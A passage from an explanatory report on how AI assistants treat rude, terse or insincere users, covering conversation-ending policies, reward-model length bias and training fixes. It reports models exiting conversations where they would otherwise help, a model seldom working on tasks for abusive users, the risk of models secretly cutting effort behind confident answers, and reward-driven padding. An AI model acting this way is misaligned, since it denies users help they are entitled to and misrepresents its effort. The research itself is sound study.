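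These figures are probably too high. Many of the conversations contained another model's replies, which the researchers estimate could inflate the rates up to fourfold. They also counted 22% of exits under the question method as false positives. After adjusting for both problems, they estimate that the likely rates in real use are between 0.06% and 7%.

Some of those exits would deprive users of a good answer. In up to 13% of the continued conversations, a model left when it had the option but didn't refuse when it had no way to leave. A harmful request can justify a refusal, but when a model would otherwise have helped, only abuse by the user justifies leaving. Jailbreaks also tended to make models refuse less and leave more. The study gives developers good reason to set narrow conditions for leaving, as Anthropic did, and to check how models apply them. Letting a model leave whenever it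 prefers to would cut off far more sincere users.

In October 2026, Anthropic added a rule to its usage policy prohibiting "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) explains that the rule doesn't apply to ordinary frustration, criticism or legitimate testing. A user who calls Claude useless after a bad answer therefore doesn't break it. The article adds that ending the conversation remains the main way of enforcing the rule.

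Those exemptions aren't in the clause, so they depend on how Anthropic reads "sustained" and "needless". Both words help a sincere user, because a single outburst isn't sustained and anger about a table that Claude has mangled three times has an obvious cause. Searchable's analysis suggests that such causes are common. Testers have less protection than they might think, because a separate clause forbids jailbreaking without Anthropic's prior authorisation.

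Sood also notes that the new wording doesn't mention bans. But the policy's general terms allow Anthropic to warn users, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects any violation. A suspension is much harder to recover from than an ended chat, so Anthropic would need much better evidence before imposing one.

Prada (2026), in *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot*, found the rule darkly funny, arguing that technology companies leave women, LGBTQ+ people and racial minorities to face relentless harassment online, then rush to protect a product from insults. This is a fair complaint about the industry's priorities, though Anthropic doesn't run a social network, and protecting a model doesn't prevent anyone from protecting people. The same policy prohibits using Claude to bully or harass individuals.

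Anthropic's rule against cruelty and its conversation-ending feature concern how people treat the model, so they do little about bad faith. A sealion who politely asks for a twentieth source hasn't been cruel, and neither has the man who invented a proposal at a funeral. The rule and the feature therefore don't justify putting less effort into helping someone who merely seems insincere.

### What developers ask of their models

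OpenAI has asked its models to presume good intentions since 2024, when *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" among the default behaviours. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the principle has the highest level of authority, so developers and users can't switch it off. OpenAI has revised the document twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those updates mention new guidance on teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, along with unspecified small edits, but no change to the rules on users' intentions or honesty.

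Several of OpenAI's examples apply to terse users. Someone may paste an error message without instructions, hoping for an explanation, or code with failed tests, hoping for a fix, and the model should try to work out what they want. If that remains unclear, it should make a safe guess where possible, state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate, but avoid trivial ones. In another example, the user writes only "legal insider trading". OpenAI approves a reply explaining how company insiders can lawfully trade their own shares and rejects a refusal based on the assumption of a crime.

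The rules also mostly prevent models from punishing trolls. OpenAI tells its models to refuse a request only when the instructions they must follow require it, and not to enforce morality. They mustn't pursue OpenAI's revenue as a goal either. OpenAI doesn't mention saving its computing power by doing less for unpromising users, but a model that did so on its own initiative would be pursuing a goal nobody had given it.

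The defaults in OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec include being "thorough but efficient", and the 2025 version points out that generating text can cost users time and money. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change defaults such as tone without saying so, but must give an explicit instruction to change the defaults on truthfulness. A model may therefore take a terse message as a hint that the user wants a terse reply, but not as permission to skip the checking and present the result as its best work.

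Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would be best overall. This is useful when a message is ambiguous. Most people who send "fix it" with code attached have broken code, so Claude should fix the code. Some people who send "why are you so useless" are baiting Claude, but a short apology and a corrected table would serve the frustrated users and give the baiters very little.

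Developers put more specific instructions in system prompts, some of which they publish. In its May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic told the model to respond normally to rude users and mention the feedback button. By the time of Opus 4.5, that November, Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it didn't need to apologise to unnecessarily rude people and could insist on kindness and dignity. Neither prompt told Claude to do less work for rude users. A later model, Opus 4.8, nevertheless seldom did visible work on the task in the highly abusive conversations that Guey and colleagues created. Nobody has shown that such an instruction caused this, but a developer who allows a model to set boundaries should check that it still completes the task.

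The companies differ a little on demands for one-word answers. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.5 lets Claude decline to give a single word on a complex or contested issue if it explains why. In 2025, xAI's published instructions for Grok similarly allowed it to ignore a format that would force a partisan answer to a subjective political question. OpenAI's approved "Yes" to the question about nuclear war doesn't conflict with these policies, because it comes from a rule about questions with a clear answer. The choice between Leeds and York has no true one-word answer, so a model could decline to give one under any of these rules. It should still give the evidence in a sentence or two, since somebody might want to know.

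Written rules don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. *SpecEval* tested 16 models against such documents in 2025. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79%. Both models are now old, and their scores came from judges made by the same companies.

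OpenAI has since published its own tests to measure how well models follow its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The tests are meant to cover as many of the document's rules as possible, with a few examples each. They can reveal a model that ignores a rule altogether, but a model that is slightly less careful with terse users could easily pass.

Outsiders would find it especially hard to check whether a model follows the rules against secretly reducing effort. They can judge whether a reply is dismissive, but they usually can't see the reasoning behind it. OpenAI doesn't show users or developers its models' full reasoning, partly because it may contain material that breaks the company's own rules and partly for competitive reasons. If a model decided in that reasoning that a user wasn't worth a search, OpenAI could find the decision in its records, but the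 user would see only a confident answer.

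## How reward models favour long replies

A developer's written rules about length can conflict with what earned high scores in training. If people comparing pairs of replies chose the longer one even slightly more often, the reward model can learn to score longer replies higher even when the extra length adds nothing, and the assistant then learns to write more than anyone asked for.

### From choices to scores

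To learn from people's choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects them with its scores. Developers usually still take one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

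This probability is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. During training, the reward model scores both replies in a pair, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the person's actual choice more probable.

In one dataset of answers to general questions, people chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. If the longer answer was typically 100 tokens longer, a reward model using the formula could match that rate by adding 0.0023 points per token and learning nothing else. The longer answers may well have won because they contained more useful information, but the choices alone don't show whether people wanted the information or the length.

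A simple model of length bias is

score = quality + b × length

where b is the bonus for each token. An unbiased reward model has a b of zero.

Suppose a user demands a one-word answer on whether people from Leeds or York are thicker. One reply explains in 40 tokens that there is no evidence of a difference. Another uses 400 tokens to discuss regional stereotypes and the history of intelligence testing. Say the short reply has a quality of 1.0, the long one has a quality of 0.4, and b is 0.002.

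| Reply | Quality | Length bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (40 tokens) | 1.0 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| Long (400 tokens) | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Training therefore favours the long reply. Its 360 extra tokens add 0.72 points to its score, more than the 0.6 it loses on quality. With fewer than 300 extra tokens, it would have scored lower than the short reply.

By quality alone, the formula gives a 35% chance that a person prefers the long reply, and the length bonus raises this to 53%. Reinforcement learning can magnify this error. The usual method rewards high scores and penalises the assistant for drifting away from the model it started as. If training fully optimises this trade-off, each reply's final probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β) and rescaled so that the total is 100%, where β is the strength of the drift penalty. If the assistant starts out equally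 likely to write either of these two replies and β is 0.1, it ends up writing the long one 77% of the time. Without the length bonus, it would do so less than 0.3% of the time.

### How much of the improvement was length

Researchers noticed early on that preference training made replies longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from this training was only added length. They trained small Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with good and bad replies generated by a language model).

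To separate the effect of length from that of other factors, the researchers sorted replies into bands of 20 tokens and compared the scores in each band before and after training. If the assistant had learned to write better replies of the same length, scores would have risen within the bands. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total gain in score came from higher scores within bands. Nearly all the rest came from replies moving into longer bands.

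They then removed the learned reward model and rewarded the assistant only for approaching a target length. The table compares the results, with win rates measured against the same model before reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
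| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward model trained on thousands of choices did no better than rewarding length alone. Language models judged the replies in place of human raters and may have favoured length too, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight replies from the original model gave longer answers than length-only training did (141 tokens against 118), yet those answers won only 48% of the time. Training for length apparently also made the writing more descriptive.

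The preference data favoured long replies only slightly, so the reward models had exaggerated the preference. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the models learned. On most pairs, the models never became confident about which reply was better. When they were confident, they usually favoured the longer reply, including in many pairs where that was wrong.

The bias towards long replies persists even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to an implicit score, which depends on how much more likely the assistant has become to write a reply since training began. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used two datasets in which the preferred replies were only 5% and 8% longer than the rejected ones.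 The trained models wrote replies about twice as long as those in the data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes part of the effect to DPO itself and proves that its optimisation is sensitive to length. A modified version of DPO shortened replies by 10 to 40% and performed better.

Benchmarks can hide the problem if their judges have the same bias. AlpacaEval has a language model compare a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) gave the baseline model an added instruction about length and compared its new answers with its original ones. The new answers won 22.9% of the comparisons when the model was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. A developer could therefore raise a model's ranking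 without improving the model.

### Corrections

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts points for every token. In the Leeds example, a penalty of 0.002 per token cancels the bonus and brings the scores back to 1.0 and 0.4. Real developers don't know b, and it may vary from one prompt to another. When Singhal and colleagues tried a penalty, training failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets. On RLCD, the penalty shortened replies from 94 tokens to 72, but the shorter replies won only 44% of comparisons with those from the model trained without a penalty.

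Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO by adding a constant times the difference in length between two replies to the difference in their scores. The assistant then learns less from a pair when people preferred the longer reply, because length already accounts for part of the choice, and more when they preferred the shorter one. A developer can also keep replies short by keeping the assistant close to its starting point, but then it improves less in other ways. At the same average length, models trained with the penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than models kept close to their starting point.

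A length penalty can also make a model less accurate and more confident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with penalties of different strengths. The strongest cut the average reply from 204 tokens to 170 and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%. The same training without the penalty changed neither trivia accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty was responsible.

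Hedging takes words, so a penalty on length discourages it, and reward models already tend to score confident replies higher. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as pressure moving from one bias to another. They also prove that testing on a fixed set of replies can't, in general, reveal the problem, because the assistant may learn to write replies unlike any in the set. Developers have to train an assistant with the corrected reward and then check its accuracy, confidence and sycophancy as well as its length. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to rule out such a shift.

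*ODIN* (2024) instead splits the reward model's score into one output for quality and another for length, and the developer discards the length output before training the assistant. This works only if the quality output does not track length. To prevent that, a later variant in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) penalises any correlation between the quality output and the number of tokens, while encouraging the length output to correlate with it.

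Removing the correlation altogether goes too far if people sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer. Bu and colleagues therefore added a third component that uses the prompt to set how much length should count. They used pairs of WebGPT answers to compare it with *ODIN* and with balanced data, a correction described below. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and how often it failed to choose the answer people preferred.

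| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Failures when people preferred the longer answer | Failures when people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62% | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59% | 44% | 37% |
| *ODIN* | 58% | 45% | 39% |
| Weight set by the prompt | 63% | 30% | 47% |

Always choosing the longer answer would give 0% in the third column and 100% in the fourth, while choosing at random would give about 50% in both. The uncorrected model leaned towards the longer answer. The two uniform corrections fixed this, but left the reward model little better than chance when the longer answer was better.

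Regression controls adjust the output of a reward model or judge without changing the model itself. For AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, the difficulty of the request and the difference in length between the two answers. They then set the difference in length to zero and recalculated the win rates. After this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the different instructions about length. The new rankings also matched people's votes on Chatbot Arena more closely (a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94).

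*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* applies a similar idea to a reward model's scores. It estimates the average score of replies of about the same length and subtracts it, so a 400-token reply is compared with the typical 400-token reply. This raised the scores of 33 reward models on a standard benchmark by an average of 3.11 points. But if long replies are better on average, the subtraction removes some credit they deserve along with the bias.

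The method can also work on average but fail on individual prompts. When Lamparth and colleagues retested it on AlpacaEval, the average correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among replies to the same prompt, all four of the newest reward models now favoured shorter ones, three of them with a stronger bias than before. On maths problems, all five reward models ended up favouring longer replies. An assistant in training learns mainly from comparing replies to the same prompt, so a developer who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the method had worked.

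Rebalancing addresses the bias in the data. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for example, there were as many in which the preferred reply was 20 tokens longer as 20 tokens shorter. This worked very well on the technical questions, where the trained assistant's replies averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with those of the model trained on unbalanced data. On WebGPT, rebalancing removed the correlation with length but left the reward model right only 52.6% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate new pairs instead of removing old ones, and design them to separate the quality of the content from its wordiness.

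### Newer reward models and judges

For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model write plain and padded versions of the same answers to 100 questions. They tested four open reward models and three chatbots acting as judges, and report a 60.1% preference for the padded versions. People judged the same pairs, and across five features (padding, jargon, vagueness, list formatting and flattery) the models disagreed with the majority of people 39.4% of the time. On average, people slightly preferred answers without these features, while a reward model favoured answers with them.

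They then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which they had deliberately made the losing reply worse in one of these ways. The models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but their disagreement over length fell by only 3.4. Adding pairs in which the padded reply loses is evidently not enough to teach a reward model when people consider length padding.

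Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem came with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a much wordier correct answer, averaging 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would choose each correct answer over the incorrect one equally often. An older model did no better than chance with the concise correct answer but usually chose the wordy one, so it was probably rewarding length. Several newer models did worse with the wordy answer, and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

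Fein and colleagues largely corrected both errors. They compared a reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise correct answers, took the average difference as a direction that represents wordiness, and removed that component from its activity on each new reply. Average accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed, going from 70.1% to 69.3%. These were open reward models, but the companies behind the main assistants keep theirs private, so outsiders can't tell whether those favour long or short replies.

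Results conflict on whether language models acting as judges prefer longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias (below 0.011) in any of its 21 judges, but warns against assuming that this holds for other tasks or instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used pairs in which one answer was padded, and found a strong preference for the padded answer in Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40), almost no preference in GPT-4o (−0.04) and a mild preference for the concise answer in Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12). When the shorter answer was instead cut off, all five judges usually chose the complete one, so even a preference against padding wasn't simply a preference for short answers.

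In November, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reported that four judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of the extra words may have carried facts that the other summary left out, so this figure may overstate the bias. The padded pairs are better evidence because their extra words added nothing. Together, these results suggest that length bias now depends heavily on the judge and the task, and that developers have to measure it for the judge they use.

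### Replies to bait and to "fix it"

Long replies to nearly empty messages are well documented. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Sixty of the prompts contained almost no information, for example "ok", "help", "fix this" or a row of emoji. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest adequate reply, often a question like "Could you clarify your question?", and counted how many extra characters each model wrote.

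On these sixty prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically wrote 18 unnecessary characters and GPT-5.2 wrote 190, or about two or three sentences. GPT-5.2 was still among the ten least wordy models. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but release date explained only about 4% of the variation. An earlier comparison, *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), found that many models wrote three to ten times as much as the reference answers in several datasets, and some often wrote more than ten times as much.

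These studies measured the length of replies without testing what caused it. Singhal and colleagues showed that a biased reward lengthens replies in small models, so it is reasonable to suspect the same cause when a chatbot answers "ok" with a paragraph. But nobody has traced a particular assistant's reply to "ok" back to its reward model, and the habit could also come from long sample answers used in fine-tuning. Some of what Borisov and colleagues count as excess may be useful, such as a line asking someone who typed "fix this" to paste the code and the error message.

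There is even less evidence about replies to bait. The Leeds example shows that length bias could reward an essay, but its quality and bonus figures are invented. The available examples of real replies to trolls suggest the opposite, since Grok usually gives them a short, friendly answer. But Grok writes for a social network where posts are short, and an assistant in a private chat may behave differently.

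The length bonus is the same for 300 tokens of filler as for 300 tokens of checked facts. Correcting the bias would therefore leave someone baiting the assistant with less text to post, and the assistant could still think just as much.

Shorter replies aren't always safer, though. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and had been judged at fault by other users. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Telling someone they behaved badly seems to take more explaining. If the man with the imaginary girlfriend asks whether her family is overreacting to his proposal at a funeral, a reward that favours brevity could nudge the assistant towards saying yes. In Lamparth and colleagues' own training experiment, however, the length penalty had no clear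 effect on sycophancy.

Terse users face the opposite risk. Suppose the shop owner types "fix it" above the crashing code. A 400-token reply that repairs the page has a quality of 1.0, and a 40-token reply that only hides the error has a quality of 0.4. The reward model's length bonus averages 0.002 per token across all messages, so the developer subtracts that amount per token from every score. But for messages like this one the bonus is zero, perhaps because raters who read two-word requests were usually content with short replies. With no bias to cancel, the penalty lowers the full repair's score to 0.20 and the bad reply's to 0.32, so training favours the bad reply.

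No published experiment has tested this on terse users, though the parts of the argument have some support. Bu and colleagues found that the link between length and people's ratings varied between online forums on different subjects, so a single penalty can't suit every prompt. They also trained assistants with the corrected rewards, and the one trained with balanced data wrote 125 tokens on average, compared with 261 for the assistant trained with the uncorrected reward. On questions where people had preferred the longer of two answers, GPT-4o judged the balanced-data assistant's replies worse than the uncorrected assistant's 56% of the time and better 20% of the time. These people wanted detail and got less of it, but nothing indicates that they had written tersely.

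A length penalty could also limit an assistant's reasoning. The Llama model that became less accurate under such a penalty had no hidden reasoning, so a shorter reply may have left it less room to work out the answer. Assistants that reason before replying might be less affected if the penalty counts only the reply. If it also counts the hidden reasoning, it directly discourages the thinking and checking that a message like "fix it" may need.

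In Bu and colleagues' tests, the best method adjusted the weight given to length according to the prompt. The assistant trained this way wrote 228 tokens on average, and it beat the uncorrected one 37% of the time and lost 28% of the time. But the component that sets the weight uses only the prompt, so it could learn that people who write briefly want brief answers. That is often true, but it would still fail the shop owner.

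## Training an assistant to tell terse users from insincere ones

An assistant trained on messages labelled as sincere or trolling can learn to detect style instead of intent, as a troll detector can. In an invented set of 200 messages, 100 come from trolls and 100 from sincere users. Ninety of the trolls write tersely, and 90 of the sincere users write in full sentences. A more meaningful clue is whether a message gives the assistant something to work on, such as pasted code or an earlier reply that failed. Eighty of the sincere users provide this, compared with 20 of the trolls.

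| Message | Trolls | Sincere users |
|---|---|---|
| Terse, with something to work on | 18 | 8 |
| Terse, with nothing to work on | 72 | 2 |
| Full sentences, with something to work on | 2 | 72 |
| Full sentences, with nothing to work on | 8 | 18 |

Trolls outnumber sincere users only in the two terse rows, so the most accurate rule treats every terse message as trolling, whether or not it has an attachment. This rule is right 90% of the time on this data, but it misclassifies the shop owner who typed "fix it" above forty lines of code as a troll.

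*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses a similar toy model. It separates robust features, whose link to the label stays the same on new data, from spurious ones, whose link can change. Both predict the label in the training data, so a model trained only on that data cannot tell them apart. Terseness is spurious here if, as seems likely, most terse messages in everyday use come from people who want help.

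### Adding the missing users

The simplest remedy is to train on more conversations with sincere people who write badly. Shim and colleagues, who built the simulated users that send messages like "Book train, 2", used successful booking conversations with them to fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5 3B. After training only on cooperative users, the model completed 73.0% of tasks for users whose messages were very brief or cut off. Adding equal amounts of four kinds of difficult user raised this to 78.4%, and a larger share of brief and cut-off messages raised it to 82.3%. The model did no worse with cooperative users. But every simulated user wanted the booking, so the model never had to tell sincere users from insincere ones.

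Contrast examples go further by holding some features fixed while changing the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to edit texts just enough to reverse the label, for instance turning a positive film review into a negative one. Classifiers trained on the originals failed on the edited versions, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did well on both and relied less on irrelevant clues such as the film's genre.

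*Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs requests about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for persuasion that the model should refuse. Training on these pairs sharply reduced refusals of the harmless requests, while refusals of the harmful ones stayed high.

Training examples built around a terse message such as "lol prove it" have to differ in context, since the wording is the same. A sincere user might send it after a lesson on decimals, and an insincere one might send it after ignoring three correct proofs. The training set would also need polite, detailed messages from people who had made up their story. Nobody appears to have tested this proposal on bad-faith users.

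Suppose the developer adds 80 terse sincere messages and 80 full-sentence troll messages to the invented data, with attachments as common in each group as before. Half the terse messages now come from sincere users and half from trolls, so style no longer predicts sincerity. The best rule now goes by the attachment and is right 80% of the time. The old rule, which was right 90% of the time on the original data, would be right only half the time on the expanded data.

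The new rule still fails the 36 sincere users, out of 180, whose messages gave the assistant nothing to work on. For these messages, the training example should show the assistant asking, in one line, what is missing.

Training examples can also overcorrect. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a small model's replies match the user's dialect. Under 1% of the prompts in two public sets of preference data contained recognisable dialect, so the researchers added pairs in which the preferred reply used it. When these pairs made up a third of the data, the model also began using dialect with users who wrote in Standard English, and some of its replies to Singlish speakers used dialect features several times as heavily as the speakers had. Pairs that also penalised too much dialect, or dialect for the wrong user, avoided this. Pairs that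 always favour a long, careful answer to a short message could likewise teach an assistant to lecture everyone who writes briefly.

### Equal quality for matched pairs

Consistency training teaches an assistant to treat two versions of a request alike, without requiring it to judge anyone's sincerity. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a clean prompt with a "wrapped" one that adds an irrelevant cue. They fine-tune the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it gave the clean one. An alternative method matches the model's internal activity on the two prompts instead of its answers. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to agree with a user's wrong suggestion or comply with a jailbreak.

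For terse users, the clean prompt could be "Please could you fix this code?" and the wrapped one "fix it lol", each followed by the same code. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) uses a similar method on prompts containing errors in letters, words or sentences. It trains a model to respond alike to prompts that mean the same thing and differently to prompts that don't. Nobody seems to have tried either method on cues that suggest bad faith. The first method also can't improve on the model's own reply to the polite prompt, so if that reply skips the tests, the reply to the terse user will too.

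Reinforcement learning can compare the quality of replies instead of their wording. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested this on about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. Ordinary training with a reward model improved a small model's replies overall but widened the differences between groups. The researchers' best method has the model write several replies to each prompt in a pair, then penalises

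½ × (average score of one set − average score of the other)²

A reward model learns only from comparisons between replies to the same prompt, so its scores for replies to different prompts aren't on a common scale. The researchers therefore swap the demographic words in one set of replies and score both sets under the same prompt. AI judges rated this method highest, but the bias still grew during training, though more slowly.

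A developer could try the same approach with style by scoring the replies to "fix it" as if they answered the polite version. Differences in the replies would then show up even if the reward model normally scores short answers higher when the message is short. If replies to the polite version average 1.0 and replies to the terse one average 0.6, the penalty is half the squared gap, ½ × 0.4², or 0.08. The penalty would also fall to zero if replies to the polite version dropped to 0.6, so the developer also has to keep rewarding quality.

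Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with paired political requests in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Rewarding balance alone pushed a model towards hedging and refusing everyone equally, while rewarding helpfulness alone made it adopt whatever slant the prompt asked for. With both rewards, its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1% and its balance score from 20.9% to 61.5%. Although the helpfulness score is called Helpfulness Consistency, it averages the helpfulness of all the replies, so it doesn't directly measure how much the gap within each pair narrowed.

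A model can also learn to ignore too much. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". All four reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. By analogy, an assistant trained to ignore "lol" might also ignore "I'm only doing this to annoy you", which is real evidence of the user's aim.

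Training placed the hint before the question, and most of the methods also worked much less well when it came after the answer options. When the hint was at the very end of the prompt, two of them removed less than a tenth of the effect. Training examples for terse users should therefore include "lol" at the end of messages as well as at the start.

Demir and colleagues partly solve the problem of ignoring too much. They label each pair by whether the difference should, should not, or may change the reply, and apply the penalty only to pairs where it should not. This preserved the quality of replies that needed the demographic information. A developer could similarly require equal treatment for pairs that differ in spelling, but not for pairs in which only one user has admitted to trolling.

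### Grading against what the user needed

Equal treatment is little use if both users get a bad reply. A grader can instead check each reply against a written list of requirements, known as a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

reward = sum of (weight of each requirement × how well the reply meets it)

For the shop owner, the items on the list might be that the page loads when a product has no ratings, that the other products stay in the right order, and that the assistant ran the program. The terse message and a polite one would have the same list, so matching the user's style couldn't raise a reply's score.

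*Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model this way on prompts with complicated instructions, which had about seven requirements each. The average score on prompts held back from training rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and replies became 33% shorter. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the paper used the same held-back prompts to choose the best version of the model. Unlike training with a length-biased reward model, this method doesn't need long replies to raise scores. But someone has to know what each user wanted, and nobody has published lists of what bad-faith users want.

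### Learning when to ask

Raters who don't see how a conversation continues often prefer a confident answer to a clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore let the conversation continue before choosing the better reply. A simulated user responds to the question, the model answers, and the preference depends on whether the user wanted that answer.

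Suppose five shop owners send the same code with the message "fix it". Three want unrated products at the bottom of the list and two want them hidden. Fixing the code immediately to put them at the bottom satisfies three owners, whereas asking first could satisfy all five. If all five wanted them at the bottom, the two replies would tie, and Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the direct answer so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

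The test used short factual questions. A version of Llama 2 that always answered directly scored 21.1 on how well its answers matched the ones users wanted. Versions that always asked a clarifying question first scored 28.3 when an ordinary reward model had judged their questions, and 32.8 when the judgements came from later turns in the conversation. A version that could choose whether to ask did so about 56% of the time and scored 24.3. Much of the improvement therefore disappeared when the model had to learn when to ask as well as what to ask.

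*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to longer tasks. It simulates a few turns after each possible reply and scores the resulting conversation for success and engagement, minus a penalty for the amount of text. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

It also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it directly answered 72.3% of clear questions, down from 90.4%. One participant in the writing study complained that the assistant "asked me to repeat information I had already given it".

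More recent training penalises needless questions but hasn't eliminated them. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) give a model 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and deduct 0.3 for asking about a clear one or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. The model also earns points according to how much the user's response helps a separate, fixed model predict the right answer. On questions about financial tables, the larger of their two models asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous ones and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions were ambiguous, so roughly six in ten of its clarifying questions were unnecessary.

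Terse users may get a disproportionate number of clarifying questions, because a two-word message looks ambiguous even when the attached code makes its meaning clear. The simulated users in these experiments cooperate with the assistant. A developer could add some who leave after a second question and some who only want to provoke the assistant, though this is only a proposal so far.

### Reasoning less on easy requests

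Developers can also train a model to choose how much to reason. In a typical method, the model attempts each problem several times, with and without reasoning, and training favours correct answers that use fewer tokens. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes two such methods that roughly halved the length of a small model's responses without making them less accurate. But training is unstable and tends to produce a model that always reasons or never does.

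Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, make this training more efficient by adjusting only the first token, which determines whether the model starts reasoning. They report using about 2% of the computing that earlier methods needed. A model trained with another method, from *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of the problems in a fairly easy maths test and reasoned more often on harder ones.

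Most of this evidence comes from mathematics. *When2Think* (2026), for instance, trains on about 40,000 competition problems with verified solutions. A competition problem normally contains everything that makes it hard, but the difficulty of a request like "fix it" may lie in a file the assistant hasn't opened. A model that chooses at the first token would then choose before seeing the problem.

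*Ada-RS* (2026) tests the choice of whether to reason in tool-use tasks, which are closer to an assistant's ordinary work. A model trained on simple preference pairs still reasoned every time. Selecting the training examples for efficiency made the model reason much less often while maintaining its accuracy.

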